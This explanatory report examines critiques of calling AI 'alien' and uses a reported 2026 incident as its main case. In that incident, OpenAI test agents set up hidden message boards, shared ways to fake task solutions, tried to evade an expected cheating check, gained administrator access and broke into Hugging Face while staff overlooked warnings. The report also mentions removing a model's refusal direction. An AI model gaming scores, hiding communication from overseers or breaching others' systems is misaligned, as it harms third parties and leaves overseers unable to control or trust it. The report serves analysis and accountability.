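# The objection that calling AI alien hides its makers and its human sources

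## What do people mean when they call AI alien, and what do critics object to?

Alien framing means describing an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a non-human mind, species or civilization. Some people mean this as a metaphor, and others mean it literally. The usage spread after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and technologists, historians and researchers worried about catastrophic risk have all adopted it. Critics, many of them in AI ethics and the social sciences, object that "alien", a word from science fiction, hides the fact that AI systems are commercial products which companies build out of human writing and human labour.

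The dispute is about both whether calling AI alien is accurate and how the description affects readers. People often answer one of these questions while believing they have answered the other. An accurate description can still mislead, for instance by drawing attention away from AI's makers.

### How companies make a large language model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A developer first collects an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability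 the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.6 if p is 0.2 and about 0.2 if p is 0.8. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody writes rules about grammar or chemistry into the model, and whatever it can do with either comes from these adjustments. This is why its makers can print every weight and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

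At this stage the model only continues documents. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was such a model. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a history of an AI meme, Goujon and Ricci describe the two stages that turn such a model into a conversational assistant. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller body of annotated data, typically example conversations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the training program adjusts the first model's weights to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely. Developers also automate feedback, using other models to grade answers or software to check whether code runs.

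A chatbot is the finished model run in a loop. The model produces a token, software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An agent is the same model with added software that turns some of its output into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back in as text.

### Five senses of the word

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026) that writers use "alien" for several properties. They distinguish a system's capabilities, its goals, and its capacity to produce ideas that humans would be unlikely to reach, and they add a possibility of their own, that a model might use concepts humans do not have. Their division suits researchers who study the insides of models. This report uses a slightly different one, with five senses, because critics object to some more than others.

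In its mildest sense, "alien" refers to origin. Evolution produced human minds, while an optimisation program running on computer chips produced the AI model. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI relies partly on this contrast in his essay "An Alien Mind". The contrast is hard to dispute but proves little, since spreadsheets don't come from biology either.

People also call models alien because nobody can fully read their internal workings. Pierucci and colleagues give this idea its most exact form. They write M for the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, H for the part of M that humans can match to some concept of their own, and X = M \ H for whatever is left over. The members of X are "xeno-representations". To show how much room there is for them, they borrow a result about infinite sets. Every description, in words or code or formulas, is a finite string of symbols, so the descriptions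 are countable. If a model's possible internal states form an infinite set, the ways of sorting those states into two groups are uncountable, and so most of the sortings have no description at all. The proof is sound, but it holds equally for the positions of a swinging pendulum, and nobody calls a pendulum alien. (Real models store numbers at finite precision, so the strict gap closes: N states allow 2^N sortings, each describable in principle, though often at hopeless length.)

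It would matter if a trained model used such a distinction. To show that one does, Pierucci and colleagues say, researchers would have to locate the same internal structure repeatedly, change the model's behaviour by interfering with it, and still fail to give it a stable meaning in human terms. They call the existence of xeno-representations an open empirical question. They also expect a large overlap with human concepts, because developers train these models mostly on material that people produced and then shape them with human instructions and preferences. Researchers have already documented some of that overlap. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing requests, and removing it substantially reduced the refusals. The claim that nobody can read models' internal representations is therefore too strong, though it is fair to say that nobody can read all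 of them.

Another reason people call AI alien is that its abilities are uneven. A person who can write a competent essay can also count the letters in a word, but language models have made mistakes at this. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, attributes the mistakes to the way models receive text, which is in chunks called tokens rather than single letters. Such oddities depend on a model's design and may disappear with the next one, but they show why a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another, even when the two skills go together in people.

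A more worrying sense of "alien" concerns values. Pierucci and colleagues take their example from Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, who propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, ordinary human psychology is a reasonable guide to how the assistant will behave. The three researchers also describe a rival hypothesis, in which the underlying model has agency of its own and only plays the assistant, with goals that could be "alien or inscrutable". They offer this hypothesis as something to test their account against, not as a finding that such goals exist.

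Finally, "alien" can mean an independent actor. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses it this way in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (Harari and Gardels), which presents AI as "not a tool, but an alien agent". The phrase "agent civilizations", which people argued over in 2026, extends the idea from one actor to a society of them. Milička disputes that a language model on its own is an agent in the engineer's sense. A thermostat is one because it connects a small model of the world (switch on, room warms) to a sensor and a switch. A language model on its own has the world model but lacks the sensor and the switch. Milička accepts, however, that systems with direct access to computers act in the world, and he considers them a new kind of thing worth studying. Whether this sense of "alien" fits therefore depends a good deal on what software a company has attached to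 the model.

A person can accept one of these senses without accepting the others. A model could be thoroughly opaque and have no goals, or it could pursue a goal that anyone could understand. Much of the trouble starts when a writer justifies the word "alien" in a mild sense and then uses it in a strong one.

### Kelly, Harari and the shoggoth

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, used "alien" hopefully in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), his answer to a question the website Edge had asked its contributors about machines that think. "AI could just as well stand for Alien Intelligence," he wrote. He rejected the belief that human intelligence is general and that everything else is a lesser or greater amount of it. He thought human intelligence was "only one species of thinking". His examples were modest: chess programs, self-driving cars that would not get distracted, and software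 that could pick one face out of some three billion. He wanted machines that differ from people because he expected them to help with problems, such as quantum gravity, on which human thinking might be stuck. A later version that TED published makes the same point, describing an AI that approaches science like an alien and so provokes scientists to approach it differently.

Kelly (2017) used the alien framing to argue against alarm, not to forecast a takeover. He replaced the single scale of intelligence, running from mouse to human to superhuman, with a space of many dimensions in which minds differ in kind. Long Now, a foundation he co-founded, summarised his view as the claim that the inevitable rise of superhuman AI is a myth.

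Harari turned it into a warning. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, *The New York Times* printed *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, which he wrote with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. Near the end, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote, "We have summoned an alien intelligence." A critic who quotes that sentence alone leaves out what the essay says about AI's makers and human sources. It opens by comparing AI to an unsafe aeroplane that technology companies are "caught in a race" to put humanity aboard, and later complains that AI companies escape the safety checks that drug companies face. It also acknowledges the human source of the material, though in an odd way, when it says that AI could "eat the whole of human culture". Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, took that line literally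 and connected it to a lawsuit by artists, who argue that image-generating products draw on billions of pictures, including work by people who neither agreed to this nor were paid. Although the essay mentions the companies, its use of "we" could lead a reader to think that everybody did the summoning.

Harari later moved towards describing AI as an independent actor. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, he told a festival audience in London that AI is the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself, whereas a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima. He had dropped the word "tool" by the time he discussed *Nexus*, his 2024 book, with the podcaster Rich Roll. In that interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he imagines a machine that invents a drink called "Bestpresso" and prepares a cup of it unasked. He says that only something like that is really an AI, and that it follows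 "by definition" that nobody can predict how it will develop. He draws that last conclusion too quickly, because a chess program selects its own moves within limits that its owner understands perfectly well, and weather is hard to predict even though it decides nothing.

The third source is a drawing that a Twitter user, @TetraspaceWest, posted on 30 December 2022. It has two crude sketches of a many-eyed, tentacled monster, one labelled "GPT-3" and the other, which wears a small smiling mask, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". Know Your Meme, a reference site for internet jokes, lists it as the earliest known picture of its kind. Both monsters are shoggoths, creatures from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which an ancient civilization breeds them as slaves and is ruined by them. The mask stands for the last stage of training, which makes a model pleasant to talk to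 but, as the drawing presents it, leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Goujon and Ricci traced the shoggoth meme to a reply to a post whose writer complained that people could not accept that GPT-3 "is a mirror". A picture now used to show AI as strange and inhuman therefore began as a response to a remark that AI reflects humanity. A January 2023 variant gave the masked creature a speech bubble saying that it exhibited only the behaviours its creators had engineered, which Goujon and Ricci read as an accusation against OpenAI. By February another user had labelled the parts of the monster with the stages of training. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used that version to explain training in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. Elon Musk also posted a version, which got roughly 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF.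 An AI executive told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it was "the most important meme in A.I.", in a passage that Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth* reprints.

In *Meme in AI*, a note to a mailing list on American English, O'Toole (2024) quotes the meme's inventor, @TetraspaceWest, who told Roose that the monster stands for something that thinks in a way "totally different from the way that humans think". The comparison need not imply that the model is evil or sentient; it is a caution against assuming that a fluent machine is human-like. O'Toole himself takes the meme to show creatures "indifferent to the desires and needs of humanity", which adds an attitude that the inventor had left out. One reader is weak evidence about readers in general, but his reading, which a Lovecraft monster invites, clearly turns a claim about opacity into a claim about values.

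### Alien framing and anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits, such as feelings, wishes or beliefs, to things that are not human. Kelly and @TetraspaceWest both used alien framing to correct this habit. But people who call AI alien usually deny only that its mind is like a human one. They still assume it has a mind, often with purposes of its own, so critics of anthropomorphism object to alien framing too.

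Describing AI as less humanlike may not be enough to prevent misunderstandings, as a case in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) shows. In May 2023, a teacher at a university in Texas pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and failed the students when it answered yes. ChatGPT had no access to its past outputs and could not recognise machine-written text. The teacher wrongly assumed that it knew what it had done before. He could have made the same mistake while thinking of ChatGPT as an alien, because people might also expect an alien to remember its own essays.

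Gupta and colleagues, four teachers and students of writing and digital education, sorted dozens of metaphors for AI by how human they make it look. Their grid places the shoggoth among animals and humanoids, next to the "stochastic parrot", a phrase the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors used in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability. But their discussion lists the shoggoth with "assistant" and "mentor", as a metaphor implying that the system is sentient. The inconsistency is understandable, since a monster wearing a mask has something to hide, which suggests a mind. The four also disagreed about what to use instead. Some preferred plainly mechanical images, while others thought that "calculator" makes AI sound simpler and more predictable than it is, which could also be dangerous.

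Milička objects for a different reason. He distinguishes the model, which is machinery to which no human trait applies, from the characters it simulates, which can cautiously be described in human terms because they imitate humans. He grants that the shoggoth captures the characters' changing shapes and a certain inhumanness in them. But he thinks it dehumanises them without curing anthropomorphism, because people use it to demean the characters and make them seem foreign, not to work out what they are. He separately criticises the stock phrase "cold soulless machines", which attributes supposed properties of the machinery to the characters. Using that phrase, he argues, still judges the model by human standards, only unfavourably. A model cannot be cold-hearted, he writes, "just as atoms cannot be hot". Heat belongs to large collections of atoms, so calling a single atom cold is the same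 error as calling it hot.

The argument about the scale can also be applied to the shoggoth, since portraying something as a menacing monster rates it low on kindness. It has much less force against Kelly, who was trying to get rid of the single scale. Milička also says that the shoggoth is used mainly by groups who feel threatened by the technology. He gives no evidence for this, or for the claim that they use it to demean anyone, and the inventor described no such aim to Roose. Milička worries that the metaphor is unjust to the simulated characters, which separates him from Bender's parrot camp, who worry that talk of minds gives a program too much credit. He considers the demon as a replacement, because it has human traits and surprises nobody by suddenly turning inhuman, but hesitates because it would spread fear.

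### The four charges

Bender and other AI ethicists say that calling AI alien mystifies it, by making a statistical program whose construction people can explain look like an unfathomable being. Social scientists who study data workers, the people companies pay to write, label, rate or filter training material, say it hides the labour and human writing that the systems depend on. Artists and authors who object to the use of their work also have a stake in this charge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, are among those who hold that treating a system as an actor in its own right shifts blame away from the companies that build and sell it. Critics also charge the alien framing with hype. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a product by accepting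 the seller's inflated claims and turning them into warnings.

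## What did the 2026 dispute over "agent civilizations" show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the episode as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". The Indian newspaper Mint thought that, of the many articles about the incident, his seemed to have drawn the most visceral response. His account is a good case for testing the objections to alien framing because anyone can check it against two long investigations published three days earlier.

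### What the investigations found

OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to obtain a secret code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It relied on sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, to keep the agents away from the internet. Most of the activity behind the break-in came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

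Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

Three outside investigators came from two nonprofits, METR, which tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the rest.

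According to the investigators, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret code for any task without solving it, and OpenAI's automatic scorer would apparently have accepted those codes. But the agents had read a paper describing ExploitGym and reasoned that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, but OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online.

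OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Staff took it offline the next day, after discovering that agents had gained administrator access. They restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared a day later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI discovered its part in it only on 20 July, after an alarm about activity in its research systems. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios'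 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

This timeline comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they flag. So although outsiders have examined the agents closely, the public still relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its employees knew and decided.

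### Patel's essay and the replies

Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) sets out to tell the whole story "in plain English". The first of his three civilizations is the message board of May to early July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. He compares the agent that started the main board to Philip of Macedon, and the agent that took over the coordination to Alexander the Great. He describes the agents as "giddy with excitement" when they find one another, and guesses that a few hours of failed attempts felt to them like a week.

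Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied on X the next day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reprinted the core of Seth's argument on 31 August in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", but he gave three reasons for thinking Patel's language dangerous: it distracts attention from the lax sandboxing and testing that allowed the attack, it may lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and its talk of agents dying or suffering feeds calls for AI rights. Only the second reason is about accuracy; the other two are about effects on readers. The third will trouble only people who already think that AI has no claim to rights. Marcus sided with Seth and applied to Patel's essay a remark by Douglas Hofstadter,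 who had compared the futurist Ray Kurzweil's ideas to good food blended with dog excrement.

Other critics focused more on the company than on consciousness. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who told people to "follow the money". Catalini argued that AI laboratories are in a race, so anything that slows down better models, including security, goes against their strongest incentive. That could explain why OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, though OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the decision. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus also quotes, asked, "WHERE ARE THE HUMANS".

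The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, complained that Patel's science-fiction story distracts from the culpability of people at OpenAI. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she wrote. She pointed out that neither investigation mentions "civilizations". She also objected to the word "labs", because it makes businesses raising billions of dollars sound like scientific institutions.

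Patel defended himself in an addendum, which Wright quotes. He wrote that if he "encountered an alien species behaving this way", he would not hesitate to call its collective a civilization. He was referring to over a thousand agents that set up a secret channel, organised hierarchies and sacrificed themselves for shared goals. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and motivation when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of" without it. Patel may have revised that sentence, because Olson quotes it with "difficult" in place of "impossible", which makes the claim weaker and much easier to defend.

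He had allies, some of them inside the industry. An OpenAI researcher known as roon called "agent civilization" an "apt and correct term", according to The Blaze's *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (2026). He argued that the models had developed technology in joint research projects and engaged in forms of trade. Jack Clark, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, praised the essay as excellent in *Import AI 471* (2026). He was alarmed by what he called "a culture of emergent cooperation", since people have historically been bad at cooperating in this way. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra based that judgement on the agents' motives and on what they had managed to do, so someone could share her alarm without accepting the word "civilization".

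### One phrase written three ways

Patel writes that the civilizations "got started, then got wiped out, only to reemerge from the predecessor's ashes". A writer can describe the same events between May and July in at least three ways by changing the subject of the sentences.

With the agents as characters, the story goes like this:

Agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages, and they used the messages to share ways of cheating. OpenAI shut down their message board on 5 July. Three days later, agents that also had impossible tasks built another one.

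This version explains how the agents coordinated the attack. They divided up work, warned newcomers about mistakes and passed on what they had learned, and it would be hard to describe any of that without treating them as acting for reasons. But the second board is harder to explain this way, because the agents of July were new runs with no memory of May, and a reader has to imagine some surviving tradition that connects the two groups.

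With the training process as the cause, the connection is easier to see:

During training, a program strengthened whatever behaviour had earned the model a reward. Sometimes that behaviour was getting round a blocked tool or leaving notes for other agents. When OpenAI then tested the model on tasks with similar obstacles, the model behaved similarly.

The evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which trained the research model while the earlier message board existed. It reviewed the logs of one training run and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The "ashes" Patel describes were largely the model's weights. However, OpenAI has shown only that the behaviour grew during training. It has not retrained the model without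 those rewards to see whether the attack would still have happened. This version also describes training as if nobody had chosen the tasks or the rewards.

With OpenAI as the grammatical subject, the people come back:

OpenAI gave a very persistent model tasks it could not complete, and connected its agents to a shared store. Some of its staff saw the agents exchanging messages in May and June and let testing continue. They shut down the store on 5 July, restarted the tests on 7 July, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over.

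An investigator or a court would want this version because it identifies decisions that somebody could have made differently. But it doesn't explain the agents' behavior well. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and a list of management errors can't explain why only about 1,200 joined the main board. It also wouldn't help anyone guess what the same model might do in a better sandbox.

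None of the three versions is false, and a writer could combine them in one paragraph. METR had asked for a similar combination before Patel wrote his essay. The Decoder, a news site, reported that METR wanted investigations of such incidents to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Patel's stronger claim, that the behaviour is impossible to understand without the language of intention, fails for the re-emergence, which the training version explains better, but is more plausible for the cooperation on the board.

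A writer can also obscure the company's role without mentioning civilizations. In the blog post that accompanied its report, OpenAI wrote that the models, "operating under reduced safeguards", had communicated through unauthorised channels and accessed other companies' systems. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, but the models are the subject of every verb in its description. Critics who objected only to Patel's reference to the Macedonians did not address this wording.

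### Did the agents do what their code told them?

"Agents do what their code tells them to do," Seth wrote, "just as water finds its way down a slope." If "code" means instructions that a programmer wrote, this is wrong, because the agents' behaviour came out of training. OpenAI instructed the agents in writing to use only the flaw they had been given, and nobody at the company wrote software telling them to set up a message board.

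OpenAI gives the example of an agent it asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original anyway and copied it. The scorer rewarded the copy, and the training program then made that sort of cheating more likely. Seth's image of water fits this case better than his remark about code, because OpenAI shaped the training without knowing what behavior would result.

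The Notes from the Circus essay *Depth, Not Kind* takes Seth's side and goes further. It attacks *The Economist* for a headline about a "horde" of agents that "conspired", and argues that every verb in the story could be reworded to remove the agency without changing anything else. On this view, the story involves only a test, a score, and systems built to seek higher scores.

The agents already had codes that would have earned them a pass, and a system that simply pursued a higher score would have submitted them. These agents instead spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist, which we can explain only by saying that they expected one. "Expected" here means that something in their reasoning was mistaken and shaped what they did next; it need not refer to a feeling. An engineer could have predicted the agents' interest in the scorer by knowing about this expectation, but not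 by knowing only about the score.

Nothing similar depends on the word "giddy". Wijk and colleagues found an agent whose log contained "OH MY GOD!" when it came across the message board, but the log is evidence of what text the model produced, and people often write such things in the material that models learn from. The agents would have acted the same way whether or not they felt any excitement. Seth is right about Patel's prose on this point, but his claim that agents "do not experience anything" goes beyond what either investigation tested.

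A less human description can also be less accurate. In July, before the investigators had read the transcripts, a heading in Fortune (2026) said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". This reassuring, machine-like account got the central fact wrong. Wijk and colleagues later found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggest a way to explain the human-sounding logs without human feelings. They think an agent plays roles it has learned from human writing and is liable to slip from one role into another. Their best example is an agent that apparently stopped once it realised what it was taking part in, then rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Its log recorded "Wow crucial." Farrell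 and Shalizi think the message switched the agent to a different story. They ran no experiment to test this interpretation, but it fits the sudden reversal better than either loyalty to a civilization or the steady pursuit of a score.

### Was it a civilization?

The case for calling the agents a civilization is that they were organised. They had a coordinator, a division of labour and rules for settling conflicts, and OpenAI described them as an "automated agent collective". But a civilization normally outlasts its members and keeps itself going. The main board was active for about five days during the period that the outside investigators studied, and its members were runs of a few models, nearly all stuck on the same test. Anything that carried over from one of Patel's civilizations to the next did so through OpenAI's training or through files that earlier agents had left.

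Patel's comparison with an alien species adds assumptions. Explorers who met a thousand strangers with a hierarchy and a secret channel would reasonably infer things they had not seen, such as a history, a way of raising the young, and an ability to live without the explorers. The agents' background is already known. OpenAI started every one of them, chose their tasks and paid for the computers, and its staff shut them down in late July. "Collective" covers everything the investigators observed, while "civilization" adds an independence they did not observe, which makes a reader less likely to ask who was in charge.

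### Did readers miss the human failures?

Patel discusses OpenAI's conduct, though some of his critics wrote as if he had left the company out. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and reports that OpenAI gave its models impossible tasks by accident and wiped the first message board without understanding what it was. He also writes that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy", referring to the missing check in the scorer.

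Patel is too kind to OpenAI about what its staff knew. His opening describes humans as "more or less in the dark", and he writes that when OpenAI repaired the store in July, it had not realised that agents were using it to communicate. According to OpenAI's report, one of its teams had seen a message-board exchange in May, and its responders had identified the board on 27 June. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents missed its significance. So some employees knew, and either the right people weren't told or they weren't worried, which is more ordinary and more damaging than a secret nobody suspected. Patel could have made the same mistake in dry prose, but it suited a story about a conspiracy, which needs people who suspect nothing.

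It is harder to establish whether readers overlooked the failures that Patel did report. The Blaze claimed that "roughly zero outrage" had greeted the part about clueless humans, because everyone was busy arguing over "civilization". That is an exaggeration, since Seth, Catalini, Kubin and Olson all brought up the company's conduct. But they were critics looking for it, and the argument over one word did take up attention that they wanted for sandboxing. Clark's reaction is better evidence because he read the essay sympathetically. He concluded that humans might lose a conflict with machines that cooperate so well, and he did not discuss the warnings of May and June. But he had also read several other accounts and already worried about such conflicts, so his reaction can't be attributed to Patel's wording. Separating these influences would require experiments that change only the wording.

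Three months of strange behaviour by agents did not stop public officials from asking OpenAI to explain itself. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had sent the company a subpoena that same week, and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. They did so several days before Patel published his essay, so their actions are not evidence of its effect.

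## Does the word "alien" mystify a statistical system?

Seth complained that Patel used the wrong kind of words for software. Computer scientists were already making this complaint about one another's programs in the 1970s. Critics who now say that "alien" mystifies AI also worry that people who believe nobody could understand a system may stop asking how it works and who built it.

### Names that promise too much

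In a classic warning, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) objected to colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they recorded what the programmer hoped the code did. A computer runs the same instructions whatever their name, so McDermott advised replacing the name with a meaningless one, such as G0034, and checking whether anyone still believed that the code understood something. For example, one kind of program stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. Once a programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which is very little information about happiness.

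The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the warning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she blames overconfident predictions about AI on a few fallacies. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People say it is "reading" and then assume it does roughly what a human reader does. Critics now make the same objection to "reasoning", the usual name for the text a model writes before giving its answer. According to the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Kambhampati and colleagues consider that word wishful too, and argue that it has led even experts to overestimate what models can do.

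AI's critics aren't the only people who use the test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, recommends it in *Truly Part of You*.

The test gives different results for the two words in "alien mind". The names McDermott complained about credited his colleagues' programs with familiar abilities, and "mind" is as wishful as any of them. "Alien" discourages people from assuming such abilities, and using it to name a procedure would signal that the programmer didn't know what the procedure did.

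The critics' best-known metaphor is the stochastic parrot, which Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model combines words according to how often they go together, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Baria and Cross report in *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021) that when testers tried GPT-3 as a healthcare chatbot, it suggested that a fake patient who felt bad should commit suicide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked in a December 2022 tweet that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u".

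The parrot metaphor fit GPT-3, which only continued documents, better than it fits the models of 2026. The newer models' token probabilities depend on what was rewarded in training as well as on what people wrote.

### Magic that works

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) is mainly about what happens when AI products work, whereas people who accuse the industry of hype often mean that its products don't work as advertised. The paper uses "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents a system as magical, because nobody can explain it, and also as accurate enough to reveal who people really are. The makers then have the "power without responsibility" of the article's subtitle, because the accuracy gives them authority over other people and the mystery gives them an excuse when something goes wrong.

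Their most telling case is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who claimed that software could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They used pictures of white men and women from a dating website where users had stated their orientation. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a standard statistical formula predicted orientation from those numbers. The predictions were right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, against 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain information about sexual orientation that the human brain can't detect, and speculated about hormones in the womb. But people choose and pose their dating photographs, and the network could have picked up on that. The mystification charge is strongest here, because a story about superhuman perception drew attention away from a more ordinary explanation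 that somebody should have ruled out first.

Campolo and Crawford also object to the word "alien". In 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, compared the play of its program AlphaZero to that of a chess-playing alien. They argue that such language places a system "outside of understanding, outside of regulation, outside of responsibility", and that seemingly alien insights come from patterns in enormous amounts of data about everyday life. That is true of the face classifier but not of AlphaZero, which, as they acknowledge, learned by playing against itself without studying human games. Its style of play did not come from people, although people wrote the program and paid for the computers, so "alien" was a fair description of it, as it is of few other systems.

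Other writers go further and treat the mystery as a strategy. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that inflated language lets developers claim to have built something very powerful for which they bear no responsibility, and notes that a privacy centre at Georgetown University stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" in 2022. In the legal article *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) say that companies use claims of magic to avoid legal and moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford's account doesn't depend on such a motive, because they found the same talk among experts, critics and the public. In two of their examples, François Chollet and Ali Rahimi, both then at Google, used "magic spells" and "alchemy" as insults, to complain that their field didn't understand its own methods. Such admissions give outsiders more reason to demand tests, rather than helping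 companies avoid responsibility. Campolo and Crawford show convincingly that people talk about AI as magic, but they don't document a company that escaped blame because of it.

### Is the mystery real?

Bender (2026) doubts that there is much to mystify, arguing in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" names no coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and generate text, and she thinks grouping them creates the illusion of one flexible thing that can do everything. She is right that a protein program and a chess engine are separate systems built for separate purposes. Her claim that all these systems are purpose-built is weaker, because a single language model now translates, writes software and operates a computer.

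She attributes the apparent mind in a chatbot to how people read. To understand a sentence, a reader works out what the writer must have meant, given what they both know, and so has to imagine a mind behind the words. Readers do this automatically, even when a program produced the words. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that followed a few rules to turn a user's statements into questions. He expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise it understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

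In a footnote, Bender calls it "quite suspect" when people who promote language models say the source of the models' abilities is mysterious. She attaches the note to the idea that whoever can build a thing can understand it. But later in the same article she criticises AI researchers who assume that building a copy of human thought would explain human thought. If building something doesn't guarantee understanding it, there is nothing suspicious about a developer who can't explain a model they built.

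The rest of the footnote contains a better argument. Claims about a model's abilities often rest on its scores in a limited set of tests, and Bender suggests that testers may be seeing "reasoning" where there is only a good match to word patterns. This is a serious warning about test scores, and ELIZA shows why people should heed it, but it can't explain July's break-in at Hugging Face. A sympathetic reader can imagine the excitement in an agent's "OH MY GOD!", but gaining administrator access to a server doesn't depend on how anyone reads the agent's words.

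### What Pachocki claims

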